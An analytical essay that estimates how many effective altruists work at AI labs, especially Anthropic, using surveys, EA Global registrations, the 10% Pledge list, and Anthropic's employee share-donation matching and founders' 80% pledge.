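Recruitment is a more serious problem. AE Studio found nearly all its participants by posting on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and it offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. Alignment researchers who read neither site would probably never have seen the survey, and the donation would appeal most to people who already care about giving. One respondent found the survey in the Slack workspace of AI Safety Camp, a training programme that had funding troubles at the time, and said the donation was a strong motive for filling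 it in. This respondent was also not sure they counted as an alignment researcher.

This respondent also found that the sample's make-up affected the results. Around 55% of those who had published a paper supported pausing or drastically slowing AI development, compared with about 75% of those who hadn't. AE Studio replied that its main findings held up when it filtered the data in such ways. Filtering helps with differences between people in the sample, but it can't correct for the absence of people who never saw the post.

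A hypothetical example shows how much this could inflate the share of effective altruists. A lab's safety team has 100 members, 40 of them effective altruists. A survey posted on the movement's forum gets replies from 30% of the effective altruists and 10% of everyone else, so 12 effective altruists and 6 others reply. Effective altruists then make up two thirds of the respondents but 40% of the team. The survey multiplies the true odds of being an effective altruist by the ratio of the two response rates, which is three here, so odds of 40 to 60 become 2 to 1. Anyone who knew the ratio could correct for it, but a survey that recruits through an open post provides no way to work it out.

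Even a perfect survey of that team would not cover the rest of the company. If the lab employs 5,000 people, the team's 40 effective altruists are 0.8% of the company's staff. If 1% of the other 4,900 employees are also effective altruists, the total is 89, or 1.8%. If 5% are, the total is 285, or 5.7%, and most of them work outside the safety team, among engineers, lawyers and salespeople whom a survey of alignment researchers would not contact.

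### Dropping the label and keeping the ideas

Surveys could in principle separate people who left the movement after 2022 from people who only stopped using its name. Ballan reports that average agreement with ideas associated with effective altruism has changed little since 2022. Satisfaction with the community fell after FTX collapsed, though Rethink Priorities' *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* describes it as still positive overall. Average satisfaction on a ten-point scale was 7.26 in 2020, 7.16 in 2022 and 7.11 in 2024.

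The EA Survey can't show that effective altruists kept their beliefs but became reluctant to use the label, because people who reject the label have little reason to fill in a survey named after it. If a thousand people had dropped the label in 2023 but kept their beliefs, they would have disappeared from the sample, and average agreement among the remaining respondents might not have changed. The drop in respondents between 2022 and 2024 is consistent with this explanation, but equally consistent with a lack of interest in surveys. Distinguishing the two would require following the same people over several years, including those who left.

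More direct evidence of reticence comes from a 2024 survey in which Rethink Priorities asked people how comfortable they felt telling others about their involvement in effective altruism. 53% chose an answer above the midpoint of the scale, so almost half were neutral or uncomfortable, even though they were willing to spend time on a survey for the movement. The results aren't broken down by employer, but lab staff have had more reason than most to be careful since their companies became political targets.

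Asking lab employees about their beliefs, rather than whether they identify as effective altruists, would also produce errors. When Rethink Priorities asked effective altruists whether the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good, one group tended to agree and another tended to disagree. In AE Studio's sample, only about a quarter thought causes focused on the long-term future should be the movement's main concern. A test based on such beliefs would miss many committed effective altruists and include employees who reached the same views by reading science fiction. Asking separately about the label, the ideas, and any events or groups a person takes part in would show how much the answers differ.

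Such a survey would cost little at a lab, which has far fewer people than the general public and a far higher share of effective altruists. When researchers questioned about 6,000 members of the public, they found roughly 150 who plausibly knew what the term "effective altruism" meant and no more than three who seemed at all involved. If 5% of a lab's 5,000 employees were effective altruists, a random sample of 400 would usually give an estimate between 3% and 7%.

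That range assumes that everyone replies. If only 200 of the 400 did, and 10 of them said they were effective altruists, the figure would still be 5% among those who replied. The share of the full sample would be 2.5% if none of those who didn't reply were effective altruists, and 10% if 15% of them were.

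## Forum profiles, conference registrations and the 10% Pledge

People also record a connection to effective altruism when they open an account on the EA Forum, register for a conference or sign the 10% Pledge. These records carry names, so a researcher could compare them with a list of a lab's staff, which is impossible with anonymous survey answers. Transformer's tally of registrations for a conference in February 2026 appears to be the only published count of lab employees from such records.

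### Profiles on the EA Forum

A Forum profile has a display name, an optional biography and a dated history of the user's posts and comments. Some users name their employer in the biography, and others reveal it in what they post. For example, Klijnstra's (2026) user page includes comments about Giving What We Can's growth targets that repeatedly use "we", so a reader can guess that Klijnstra works with the organization.

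A researcher could count lab staff by searching the biographies for the names of the labs. Nobody appears to have published such a count, and it would miss many people. The Anthropic employee who joined the argument over the company's candour wrote under a pseudonym and mentioned the job in brackets inside a comment. A search for real names would not find this person, and a search of biographies would work only if the biography also named the employer. In the comment, the writer names their employer and says plainly that they are an effective altruist, but without a real name, nobody can check this against a staff list or tell whether they still work there.

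Lab employees have good reasons to post this way or not at all. Journalists can search a person's Forum history for old public statements. Joe Carlsmith showed a post to his employer's communications staff before publishing it, and many people would rather write nothing than do that. Others only read the Forum, which is open to anyone, so an employee could follow it every day for years without creating an account.

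A tally would also wrongly include some people. Posting on the Forum doesn't make someone a supporter of the movement, and some users go there to criticise it. Biographies go out of date too, since few people remember to edit them after changing jobs. A researcher would have to check each name against a current work history, which would then supply most of the evidence.

Such a tally could measure only how many employees take part in the Forum and are willing to say where they work. It probably wouldn't allow a fair comparison between labs, because OpenAI's employees are likely to be less open after seeing their company's board crisis turn into a public fight about effective altruism.

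### The February 2026 conference

Transformer reported in March 2026 that nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, had registered for an EA conference in San Francisco that February. That was more than twice the number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta Superintelligence Labs combined. Transformer did not name the conference, but the place and month match an EA Global event scheduled for 13 to 15 February.

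The article does not explain how Transformer got the numbers. They may have come from Swapcard, the conference app. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *What are EA Global and EAGx Events?*, accepted attendees get access to the app one or two weeks before an event, make a profile describing what they do, and look through other profiles for people to meet. Anyone with a ticket could have counted the profiles that mentioned Anthropic. A count made this way would leave out employees who didn't fill in a profile or didn't name the company.

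Calculating the share of staff requires Anthropic's headcount in mid-February, a date between those of two published figures. Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to its registration filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). If the company added the same number of people each month, it had about 3,700 employees by the conference. If it grew by the same percentage each month, it had about 2,900. The table also includes a headcount of 2,000, which would be right only if most of the hiring came after the conference.

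| Assumed headcount, February 2026 | 30 registrants | 27, without the recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| 2,900 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 3,700 | 0.8% | 0.7% |

About 1% of Anthropic's staff, then, registered for this conference. "Nearly 30" means 29 at most, so these percentages are slightly too high.

### What registering involves

Registering for EA Global takes more commitment than opening a Forum account. Applicants describe their plans and what they have done so far, and staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism decide whether to admit them. Accepted applicants then register, usually by buying a ticket. The default price is $500, but the centre also offers cheaper and free tickets. A person with no interest in the movement is unlikely to go through this process.

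Admission is not very selective, though. The Centre for Effective Altruism accepted 84% of the 3,460 people who applied in 2024, up from 68% of 1,414 in 2019. It looks for applicants who understand the movement's core ideas and can act on them, and turns away people who mainly want to socialise. Applicants can disagree with the movement if they explain their reasons.

In 2024 the centre also began giving less weight to familiarity with effective altruism for applicants with a lot of work experience. It sometimes admits people who know little about the movement but have scarce skills, money or influence. An experienced engineer from a frontier lab could have all three. The lab staff this count covers are therefore among the people most likely to be admitted without much of a tie to EA.

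The three recruiters are the clearest case of people attending EA Global to hire. They are welcome there, since the Centre for Effective Altruism wants senior people to come partly because they can offer jobs and mentoring. Subtracting these three from the total may not be enough, because a research manager with two vacancies might have gone for the same reason, and their job title wouldn't show it.

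Some people who register don't attend. In a discussion of its admissions policy, the centre reported that 216 people had cancelled their 2024 tickets because they couldn't afford to go, about 30% of all cancellations. That implies around 720 cancellations in a year when the centre approved about 2,900 applications. This hardly matters for measuring ties to the movement, because someone who applied, got in and then fell ill has shown the same interest as someone who went.

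The larger error is an undercount, because most people interested in effective altruism don't go to any given conference. The 27 or so registrants who weren't recruiters are therefore close to a lower bound on the number of interested staff. How far the true number is above that depends on what fraction of interested staff would register.

Conference attendance gives a rough idea of that fraction. *A reflection on EA Global London* (Harling, 2025) reports 1,596 attendees at the largest EA Global up to then, about a quarter of the 6,500 active effective altruists that Moss estimated worldwide for 2019. If a quarter of Anthropic's active effective altruists had registered in San Francisco, 27 registrants would mean there were about 110 at the company, or 3 to 4% of staff. If one in ten had registered, there would be 270, or 7 to 9%.

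Neither fraction measures Anthropic's staff. Many of them live near the venue, which should make them more likely to attend than members who live far away. But EA Global is a professional networking event, so people who already have the job they want have less reason to go. Some may also feel unwelcome. In 2025, one commenter on the Forum argued that Anthropic should not be welcome at EA Global and that 80,000 Hours should stop listing its vacancies. If that view spread, fewer Anthropic employees would register, whatever they thought of effective altruism.

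### Anthropic against the other labs

The comparison between labs is more informative than the count, because the conference, the admissions team and presumably the counting method were the same for all of them. If Anthropic had at most 29 registrants and the other four labs combined had less than half as many, those four had at most 14.

The other four labs almost certainly employ more people in total than Anthropic does, so the gap in registration rates is larger than the gap in the number of registrants. If their combined staff were four times Anthropic's (an invented figure), Anthropic's registration rate would have been more than eight times theirs. Without its recruiters, Anthropic would still have had about 26 registrants, nearly twice the total for the other four even if none of their registrants were recruiters.

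Factors other than belief could have widened the gap. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where EA Global planned another event for the end of May. One approval covers all of a year's EA Global conferences, so UK staff could wait for the one nearby. A count across the whole year would be fairer to Google DeepMind, but nobody appears to have published one. It would also be less affected by a few friends deciding to go together, which can noticeably change a total of 14.

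Discretion might explain why so few OpenAI staff registered. The company has its headquarters in San Francisco, so distance can't be the reason. Attendees can see one another's profiles, and the numbers can end up in the press, as they did in Transformer's article. An effective altruist at OpenAI has more to lose from such exposure than one at Anthropic, whose colleagues include several well-known pledgers.

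The comparison is good evidence that Anthropic's staff take part in EA events much more than staff at the other labs do. It is weaker evidence about how many effective altruists each lab employs, because those at some labs may be less likely to take part in events. It also doesn't show how the other four labs rank, since their 14 or fewer registrants could all have come from one company.

### How the pledge list works

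Anyone can read the list of people who have taken the 10% Pledge, though not every entry gives a real name. Giving What We Can listed 11,588 lifetime members from 122 countries in early December 2026, up from 11,028 in June. The total includes people who signed the more demanding Further Pledge. Each entry gives a number, a name and the month of signing, but no employer, job or town. In *Why are the names of pledged members made public?*, Giving What We Can compares publishing the names to a petition or a public demonstration, and says it hopes to make giving a normal part of life.

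Signing doesn't require anyone to call themselves an effective altruist, as Dario Amodei's case shows. Signers promise part of their income to "whichever organisations can most effectively use it to improve the lives of others", and the text does not mention the movement. The idea clearly came from the movement, and Toby Ord and William MacAskill are among the first ten signers. But somebody could read about the pledge in a newspaper and sign it without ever using the Forum or attending a conference, so a count of pledgers measures a commitment to giving.

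People can also take a Trial Pledge to give at least 1% of their income for a limited period. Giving What We Can had 1,853 current trial members in December, and another 5,726 people had completed a trial. Trial members' names come off the list when the period ends, so anyone using it would need dated copies. Two of the 18 oldest trial pledges on the list in June were gone by December.

### Matching names, and how it goes wrong

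A researcher could count a lab's pledgers by taking a list of its staff, looking for the same names among the pledgers, and checking that each match is the right person. The first two steps would take an afternoon, but checking the matches would be harder. Nobody appears to have published such a count for any lab.

Matching employees to pledgers by name can produce many false matches. Comparing 5,300 employees with 11,588 pledgers involves about 61 million pairs of people. If we assume, for illustration, that two unrelated people have a one in ten million chance of sharing a full name, about six pairs will match by coincidence. If we assume a chance of one in a million, about 61 will. If the company actually had 50 pledgers, the second assumption would produce around 110 matches, more than half of them wrong. The current trial members include a Martin Smith and a David King, and a company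 with thousands of employees could easily have people with the same names.

One way to correct for coincidental matches is to run the same search on a company of similar size and background that has no connection to the movement. The matches there would be mostly coincidental, so the researcher could subtract that number from the lab's total. Another way is to look only at employees with rare names, work out what share of them appear on the list, and apply that share to everyone else. This assumes that people with common names are as likely to sign as people with rare ones, which may not hold across nationalities. Some individual matches are easy to confirm, because pledgers often put the pledge's symbol, a small orange diamond, next to their names on the Forum.

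The search would also miss people. Giving What We Can's *Our Community* says that some members use initials or a pseudonym, and that others stay anonymous for reasons such as working in a sensitive occupation. A lab employee might well consider their own job sensitive. Members can also ask to have their data deleted, which removes their names without ending their pledges. Even members who use their real names can be hard to match. Giving What We Can's page has a "Will MacAskill" among its featured members and a "William MacAskill" ninth on the list, and a program that looks for identical names would count them as two people.

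Estimating the share requires only the total number of matches, which can be published without naming anyone. People who signed the 10% Pledge in order to encourage others to give did not agree to appear on a list of effective altruists at AI companies.

### The signatories everyone knows about

Three people at Anthropic have well-publicised 10% Pledges: co-founders Dario Amodei (the 43rd signatory) and Jack Clark, and Amanda Askell (the 67th). At least two of the seven co-founders have therefore signed. All seven have separately promised to give away 80% of their wealth.

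Amodei and Askell probably signed in 2010, given their low pledge numbers. Wikipedia's *Giving What We Can* puts the membership at 31 at the end of 2009 and 67 at the end of 2010. The movement was not yet called effective altruism, and Anthropic would not exist for another 11 years. The pledge at that time concerned poverty in developing countries, and Giving What We Can opened it to other causes only in late 2014, after a long debate among its members.

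Two prominent people at Anthropic were among the 67 people who had taken the pledge by the end of 2010, about 3% of the total. This is good evidence that they belonged to a small group that took giving very seriously before it was popular, and before most of the group was thinking about AI.

Two people, however, are just 0.04% of Anthropic's current staff of 5,300, and adding Clark still leaves the known signatories below 0.1%. That is about 400 times the rate in the world's population, so effective altruists can be heavily over-represented at a lab and still be a very small part of it. Pledgers are so rare worldwide that almost any company employing one will look unusual.

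Critics checked the list for these three names because Anthropic's leaders were in the news. Nobody seems to have checked how many of the other early signatories went to OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so the three pledges can't show that Anthropic has more pledgers than its competitors.

### "Dozens, if not hundreds"

After naming the three, Transformer added that "dozens, if not hundreds" of other Anthropic employees had "almost certainly" signed as well. It cited no source and did not describe searching the list. The claim reads like an inference from the company's other links to the movement, several of which Transformer mentions in the paragraph before it.

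The same two ways of estimating the headcount give Anthropic between 3,100 and 3,900 employees by the middle of March 2026. If "dozens" means at least 36 people, that is about 1% of staff. If "hundreds" means at least 200, it is between 5 and 6.5%. These are quite different claims, and it isn't clear that "almost certainly" applies to "hundreds".

For 200 to be right, about one in 55 pledgers worldwide would have to work at Anthropic. That is high for a list with members in well over a hundred countries, but not absurd for a company whose founders moved in effective altruist circles. The timing makes the figure harder to believe. Anthropic had only about 940 employees at the end of 2024, and 200 is more than a fifth of that, even before allowing for anyone who has left. Unless most of the pledgers already worked there, many must have arrived during the hiring rush that followed, or signed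 after they joined. Klijnstra puts the number of new 10% Pledges in 2025 at 1,080 worldwide, which limits how many could have come from one company.

The conference count allows another rough check. In 2019 there were about 4,400 pledgers and 6,500 active participants in effective altruism, or roughly two pledgers for every three participants. If the same ratio holds for the 110 to 270 active effective altruists at Anthropic implied by the conference count, the company would have between 75 and 180 pledgers.

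This estimate combines guesses and could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but it makes "dozens" likely and "hundreds" possible. A Forum commenter who knows many of the company's employees wrote that many founders and staff had signed the pledge early on. That gives some support, though "many" could mean a dozen people. Transformer's statement is probably right about "dozens", but it is an informed guess and shouldn't be used in calculations as if it were a count.

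### People who leave, and names that stay

These records can miss people who have tired of effective altruism's institutions but still follow its principles. An employee who stopped going to EA events in 2023 will not appear in this year's conference registrations, even if she still chooses her work and her charities by those principles. If she also never signed the pledge and has deleted her Forum account, no search of these records will distinguish her from someone who has never heard of the movement.

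The pledge list can also include people who no longer have ties to effective altruism. Giving What We Can's *How can I resign or unpledge for my pledge?* explains that members leave by submitting a form, after which their names are removed. People who lose interest are unlikely to look for the form, so those who stop giving or come to dislike the movement can stay listed for decades. The eighth entry is Peter Eckersley, with a note that he died in 2022. A match therefore proves only that a person once signed and has not formally resigned.

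These differences matter most when tracking a lab over time. The Centre for Effective Altruism received 5,988 applications for its three EA Global conferences in 2022 and 3,460 for three in 2024, a fall of 42%. It thinks the causes may include less money for travel, less marketing and a mistaken belief that it is hard to get in. The pledge list grew over the same period. A lab whose staff stayed the same could therefore have shown a fall in ties to effective altruism if measured by conference registrations, but a rise if measured by pledges.

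Using all three records together would catch more people than using one, but fewer than it might seem. Combining lists works well when people are missing from each for unrelated reasons, such as a busy weekend or a misspelt name, but here many are missing for the same reason. An employee who worries about being publicly linked to effective altruism will avoid the Forum, skip the conference and ask Giving What We Can to leave her name off its list. Her absence from all three is therefore little better as evidence that she has no ties to the movement than her absence from one.

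## Anthropic's equity donation programme and the founders' pledge

Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares. Under its equity donation programme, employees can pledge some of those shares to charity, and the company adds more of its own. About half the staff take part, including some who keep their names off every public list. That is a much higher proportion than conference registrations or known 10% Pledges would suggest. However, the terms are so generous that people with no interest in effective altruism have good reason to join.

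### How the programme works

The matching terms depend on when a person joined. EA Forum readers who tracked Anthropic's job advertisements noted that in 2022 the company offered to match new hires' share donations three to one, on up to half of their equity. By early 2025 the advertisements offered a one-to-one match on up to a quarter. The readers understood that staff who had joined by the end of 2024 kept the older terms. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that both rates still apply, citing plan documents that Anthropic filed with its S-1, the registration statement for its stock market listing.

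The next table shows the most that two employees could give if each held a hypothetical 100,000 shares. It uses a share price of $95, which is roughly where the stock traded early on its first day.

| | Joined by the end of 2024 | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Most the employee can pledge | 50,000 shares | 25,000 shares |
| Anthropic adds | 150,000 shares | 25,000 shares |
| Charity receives | 200,000 shares | 50,000 shares |
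| Value at $95 a share | $19 million | $4.75 million |

The longer-serving employee can send charities twice as many shares as she owned. Vendrov remembers a recruiter asking about two-thirds of his equity. He may have misremembered the limit or received a different offer.

Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that Anthropic gives charities its matching donations in Class N stock. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class N shares carry the same economic rights as ordinary Class A shares but no votes, and they generally convert to Class A when the holder sells them to an outsider.

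Many of the shares will go into donor-advised funds before they reach a working charity. Anthropic has partnered with companies that run such funds, including Daffy. The employee transfers shares to an account, and the organisation that runs it becomes their legal owner. The organisation can sell the shares, and the employee recommends which charities should get the proceeds. The employee can't take the shares back but has no deadline for recommending grants. According to Fortune (2026), American donors get their tax deduction when they contribute to the fund, and the law does not require the fund to pay anything out. Private foundations, by contrast, must distribute at least 5% of their assets each year.

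A pledge is therefore two steps away from a donation that a charity can spend. Neither Canelakes nor the other reporters who covered the programme explain whether employees can withdraw a pledge before handing over the shares. Anthropic's commitment to match donations is more formal. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the donation-matching plan is one of 14 material contracts attached to the S-1. In October 2026, *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* (Weinberg, 2026) reported that the figures Anthropic gave prospective investors included a large non-cash expense for charity. Giving away new shares uses no cash, but it reduces every existing shareholder's percentage of the company.

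Very little of the money had moved by spring 2026. In March, a LessWrong writer who advises donors reported, partly from private information, that staff had just sold about $5 billion of shares in a sale arranged by the company. Their donor-advised funds sold only $250 million, because either Anthropic or the fund provider had capped the amount. The writer thought around 99% of the shares meant for these funds were still only pledged. The listing in November didn't immediately change this, since most shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell. Pollard reports that many employees also can't give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

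### How many shares staff have pledged

The best public figure for the size of the pledges is indirect. Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to meet pledges made before 30 September 2026, according to *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock and that Anthropic would add about $53 billion, at roughly $95 a share.

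At that price, $53 billion is 558 million shares, so TechCrunch seems to have assumed that the whole reserve was for the company's match. That assumption is sensible, because a company doesn't need to set aside shares its employees already own. But the reserve alone isn't enough to work out how many shares employees pledged, because the company matches some pledges three to one and others one to one.

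Let *M* be the number of matching shares and *q* the fraction of pledged shares that earn the three-for-one match. On average, each pledged share then earns 3*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q* matching shares, so the number of pledged shares, *P*, is

*P* = *M* / (1 + 2*q*).

| Pledged shares matched three for one | Shares pledged by staff | Value at $95 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 183 million | $17 billion |
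| 65% | 239 million | $23 billion |
| Half | 275 million | $26 billion |
| A quarter | 367 million | $35 billion |
| None | 550 million | $52 billion |

TechCrunch's two figures imply that about 65% of the pledged shares earn the higher match. That could well be right, because the early employees tend to hold more shares, having received them when the company was worth far less. But the figure assumes a particular mix of pledgers, and neither Faisal nor Canelakes explains why. With a different mix, staff could have pledged three quarters of TechCrunch's estimate, or more than twice that estimate.

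The reserve also leaves out pledges made after September and any matching shares that Anthropic had already handed over. Some charities own Anthropic stock. Rijo found two agreements among the exhibits that let Dario Amodei vote on behalf of charitable shareholders, but those shares may not have come from employees. Pollard reports that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple behind Coefficient Giving, moved their Anthropic stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025.

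The reserve is too small for the seven co-founders to have pledged the maximum under the older terms. Together they hold about 1.69 billion shares, and matching half of those (845 million) three-for-one would require more than 2.5 billion new shares, several times the reserve. Either the founders are outside the matching programme, as one Forum commenter suspected, or they have pledged only a small part of their stakes through it.

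These calculations don't show how many people are taking part. If half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees take part, TechCrunch's estimate works out at about $8.7 million each. Probably very few of them are close to that average, because a few hundred early employees with very large holdings could account for most of the total.

### What "about half" can show

Canelakes and Faisal both report that about half of the staff take part in the programme. Canelakes mentions the plan documents in the same sentence, but such documents usually contain rules rather than participant counts, so the figure may have come from somewhere else. Neither article gives a date for the figure or explains whether it covers current employees or everyone who has ever pledged. If it describes the workforce at the end of September 2026, around 2,650 employees take part.

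Most of these people must have been hired after 2024. Even if all of the roughly 940 people employed at the end of that year had stayed and pledged, at least 1,710 participants, or 39% of later hires, would have joined since then. The true proportion is higher if any of the earlier employees left or did not pledge. The programme is clearly popular far beyond the small group that reporters met in 2023.

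Effective altruists are unlikely to be a majority of the participants. The 2,650 participants equal 41% of Moss's estimate of the number of active effective altruists worldwide. The conference count implies that 110 to 270 effective altruists work at Anthropic, and if all of them had pledged shares, they would be 4% to 10% of the participants. These numbers are rough, and Anthropic has hired many people since February, but the conference-based estimate would have to be too low by a factor of at least five for effective altruists to be a majority.

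The participation rate alone is almost no help in estimating what share of staff are effective altruists. Suppose every effective altruist at the company takes part. If they are 5% of the staff, 47% of everyone else must also take part to bring the total to half, and if they are 20%, 38% must. Both are believable, and the published figures don't help to choose between them.

Shultz infers the staff's allegiance to effective altruism from their giving. This works only if effective altruists are much more likely than their colleagues to take part in the programme, and its terms make this doubtful. Employees can choose their own charities, and the match is the same whether they give to a church, their old university or a charity that buys malaria nets.

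Tax relief makes giving cheaper still. Suppose an employee in the United States owns a share worth $95 that cost her nothing. If she sold it, tax would take a third of the money and leave her with $63. If she gives it away, she pays no tax on the gain, and a deduction worth a third of the gift saves her $32 on her other income. The gift therefore costs her about $32. With the three-for-one match, the charity gets $380, or $12 for every dollar she gives up. With the one-for-one match it gets $190, or $6 for every dollar. (The tax rates are invented, and the real saving depends on her income, her country and the type of equity.)

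An ordinary American workplace scheme is much less generous. The employer typically matches cash gifts one for one up to an annual limit, often a few thousand dollars, and usually only a minority of staff take part. Participation of about half at Anthropic is high by that standard. Anthropic's staff may be unusually charitable, but pledging shares is a different commitment from giving cash. A cash donor has less to spend that month, whereas an Anthropic employee who pledged in 2025 was promising shares that she mostly couldn't sell, from a company that might have failed, and she had other shares to keep.

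Anthropic's cut to the match offers a way to test whether staff pledged because they were committed to giving or because the terms were generous, since committed donors would probably pledge under either match. The company could compare participation among people hired in late 2024 and early 2025, who are likely to be similar in other respects. A large drop would suggest that the match was the main reason people pledged. A small drop would show only that staff like giving to charity, which many people do without having heard of effective altruism.

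### An early forecast

In spring 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion, members of the EA Forum discussed how much its employees might eventually give. One commenter thought it "very optimistic" to expect 20% of employees to donate 20% of their equity within four years. The programme's participation rate is already 50% of employees.

The second number is harder to check because employees' total holdings aren't public. If the 20% who gave held average stakes, the scenario would amount to 4% of all staff equity. The LessWrong writer later guessed that employees other than the founders own 24% of the company. Anthropic gave its new charitable fund 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company, so there are about 16.9 billion shares in total and those employees would own about 4.1 billion. TechCrunch's estimate of the pledged shares would then be 6% of staff equity, and the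 full range in the table above, 183 million to 550 million shares, would be 4.5% to 13.5%.

Pledges have therefore probably passed the level that the commenter thought too optimistic, but donations have not. The four years run until 2029, and the commenter may still be right if employees withdraw their pledges or postpone the transfers. The forecast also covered all employees. Someone who expected only the effective altruists to give would have had good reason to think 20% was high, but may have overlooked how attractive the match was to everyone else.

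The LessWrong writer guessed much higher, that 65% of staff equity was pledged for donation. Employees can pledge at most half of their shares for matching under the programme, though they may have promised more outside it. Even with the company's contribution included, TechCrunch's total would be about 800 million shares, only a fifth of the writer's figure for staff holdings. The writer called the LessWrong figures "quick guesses" and warned readers not to rely on them.

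### Where the money might go

Employees' choice of charities would be much better evidence of their ties to effective altruism than their decision to give. An employee who donates her shares to GiveWell, an animal welfare fund and a group that studies AI risk has probably absorbed the movement's ideas, even if she dislikes its name, while one who pays for a new wing at her local hospital probably hasn't. Most of the shares have yet to be transferred, so for now there are only forecasts of where they will go.

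Faisal's list of likely recipients includes GiveWell and Longview Philanthropy, both connected to effective altruism, as well as AI safety research and global health. Pollard writes that some observers expect nonprofits connected to the movement to receive the largest increases. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, a nonprofit that funds research into wild animal welfare, told Pollard that he expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy. He also thinks that midsize donors will play an outsize role, which would fit a programme with thousands of participants.

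Some organisations are spending money based on these expectations. Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July 2026, partly because it expected much more funding for such work in future. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has been stocking up on cheap mobile phones so that it could enrol many more people. The leaders of these organisations have presumably thought harder about this than people who post guesses online, and some may have spoken to the donors. However, their spending doesn't show how many effective altruists there are, because they would prepare in the same way for a few dozen very rich ones as for a thousand moderately rich ones.

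They are also hedging. Nick Allardice, GiveDirectly's chief executive, told Pollard he was cautiously optimistic, and Shorb said effective altruists have learned not to depend on any one funder. Transformer reports that in February a Coefficient Giving staff member urged organisations to prepare for more press attention if Anthropic money arrived. It also acknowledged that employees might "buy superyachts instead of anti-malaria bed nets".

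The LessWrong writer's March post went furthest in quantifying the movement's share, though its figures, too, were quick guesses. The writer put the share at about a tenth of the company, or $100 billion at a valuation of $1 trillion, and thought that, if this was right, most of the longtermist community's wealth was tied up in Anthropic stock. The writer also predicted that, within three to nine months of a listing, Anthropic staff would probably be funding longtermist work on at least the scale of Coefficient Giving, which has directed more than $8 billion to all its causes since 2014.

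A later post broke the estimate down by type of owner.

| Owner | Guessed stake in Anthropic | Guessed part of that stake going to good AI safety work | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 10% | 17% | 1.7% |
| Other staff | 24% | 14% | 3.4% |
| Investors | 66% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Total | 100% | | 7.4% |

The figure for investors is based on guesses that AI safety philanthropists hold 5% of the investors' stake and will donate 70% of it well. The writer rounded the total down to 7%. The row for other staff is the most relevant here. The writer expects a great deal of money for AI safety, but thought that employees had pledged 65% of their equity and would donate only 14% of their total equity well, which would mean that nearly four fifths of the pledged shares go to causes other than AI safety or come to nothing.

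The 14% can't be converted into a proportion of effective altruists, because "well" reflects one writer's opinion about AI safety, and an effective altruist who gave everything to malaria charities might not have qualified. A commenter thought the estimate was too hopeful, arguing that Anthropic's shareholders are far more relaxed about building powerful AI than people who want to pause it, and so will mostly fund inoffensive research of the kind that AI companies already do. Another reader doubted this because Anthropic's leaders had said it would be good to have the option of slowing down. Both were arguing about which AI safety projects would get the money, and neither tried to estimate how many of the donors were effective altruists.

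Others doubt that donations will come close to this scale. One Forum commenter wrote that it is hard to stay radically generous while getting rich, and that few people under 40 have given away even millions after a windfall. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that not many technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", although he expects people who made their money from AI to feel more urgency. Adam Nash, Daffy's chief executive, also predicts that this generation will give quickly, though his company stands to gain from the business.

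When the grants start, outsiders will struggle to trace them. The organisations that run donor-advised funds disclose which charities they pay, but don't have to disclose which donor recommended each grant. A fund provider could solve this by publishing combined totals for all its donors from Anthropic without naming anyone.

Such totals would need to include the number of donors as well as the amount given. If 100 early employees each gave $100 million to charities recommended by effective altruists, and 2,550 colleagues each gave $1 million to hospitals, schools and churches, the first group of charities would receive about 80% of the money. Newspapers could then accurately report that effective altruism dominates giving at Anthropic, even though fewer than 4% of the donors, and about 2% of the staff, had chosen those charities.

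### The founders' 80%

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each promised to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. Vendrov's recruiter had already mentioned a founders' pledge, but a Forum reader traced the first public reference to a long video from December 2024. Dario Amodei described the pledge more prominently in a January 2026 essay, and Anthropic repeated it in the S-1.

Canelakes reports that Anthropic's S-1 describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent with no legal force. The founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom. They must wait longer than employees to sell their shares, up to a year after the listing, although they may be able to sell some after about 180 days.

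The estimated value of the founders' pledge has risen quickly. One Forum commenter put it at $37.8 billion, based on the valuation from Anthropic's February 2026 fundraising. In October, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, calculated $79.4 billion from the latest private share price. At the listing price of $83, it came to $112 billion. The pledge covers about 1.35 billion shares, or 8% of the company. That is more than five times what TechCrunch estimates all the other employees have pledged, so the seven founders' decisions will affect the movement's finances more than those of 2,650 employees.

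The founders won't need to give up much control to keep their pledge. They jointly own a share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most questions put to shareholders. According to Sataua, a founder has a say in how to cast those votes as long as they keep 2% of the Class A shares they held at the listing. A founder could therefore give away 80% of their wealth, or even 98%, and still help decide those votes. The pledge would still cost each founder about $16 billion on average at the listing price.

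A promise to give away most of one's fortune fits the habits of effective altruists, but many other rich people have made one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has signed the Giving Pledge, under which billionaires promise at least half of their wealth to charity, and nobody would count him as an effective altruist on that basis. The reason Amodei gave in his essay was that people who grow rich from AI have a duty to deal with its economic effects. Sataua quotes his warning about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". This reason is not particularly characteristic of effective altruism, and it differs from the argument that a dollar does more good in a poor country than in a rich one.

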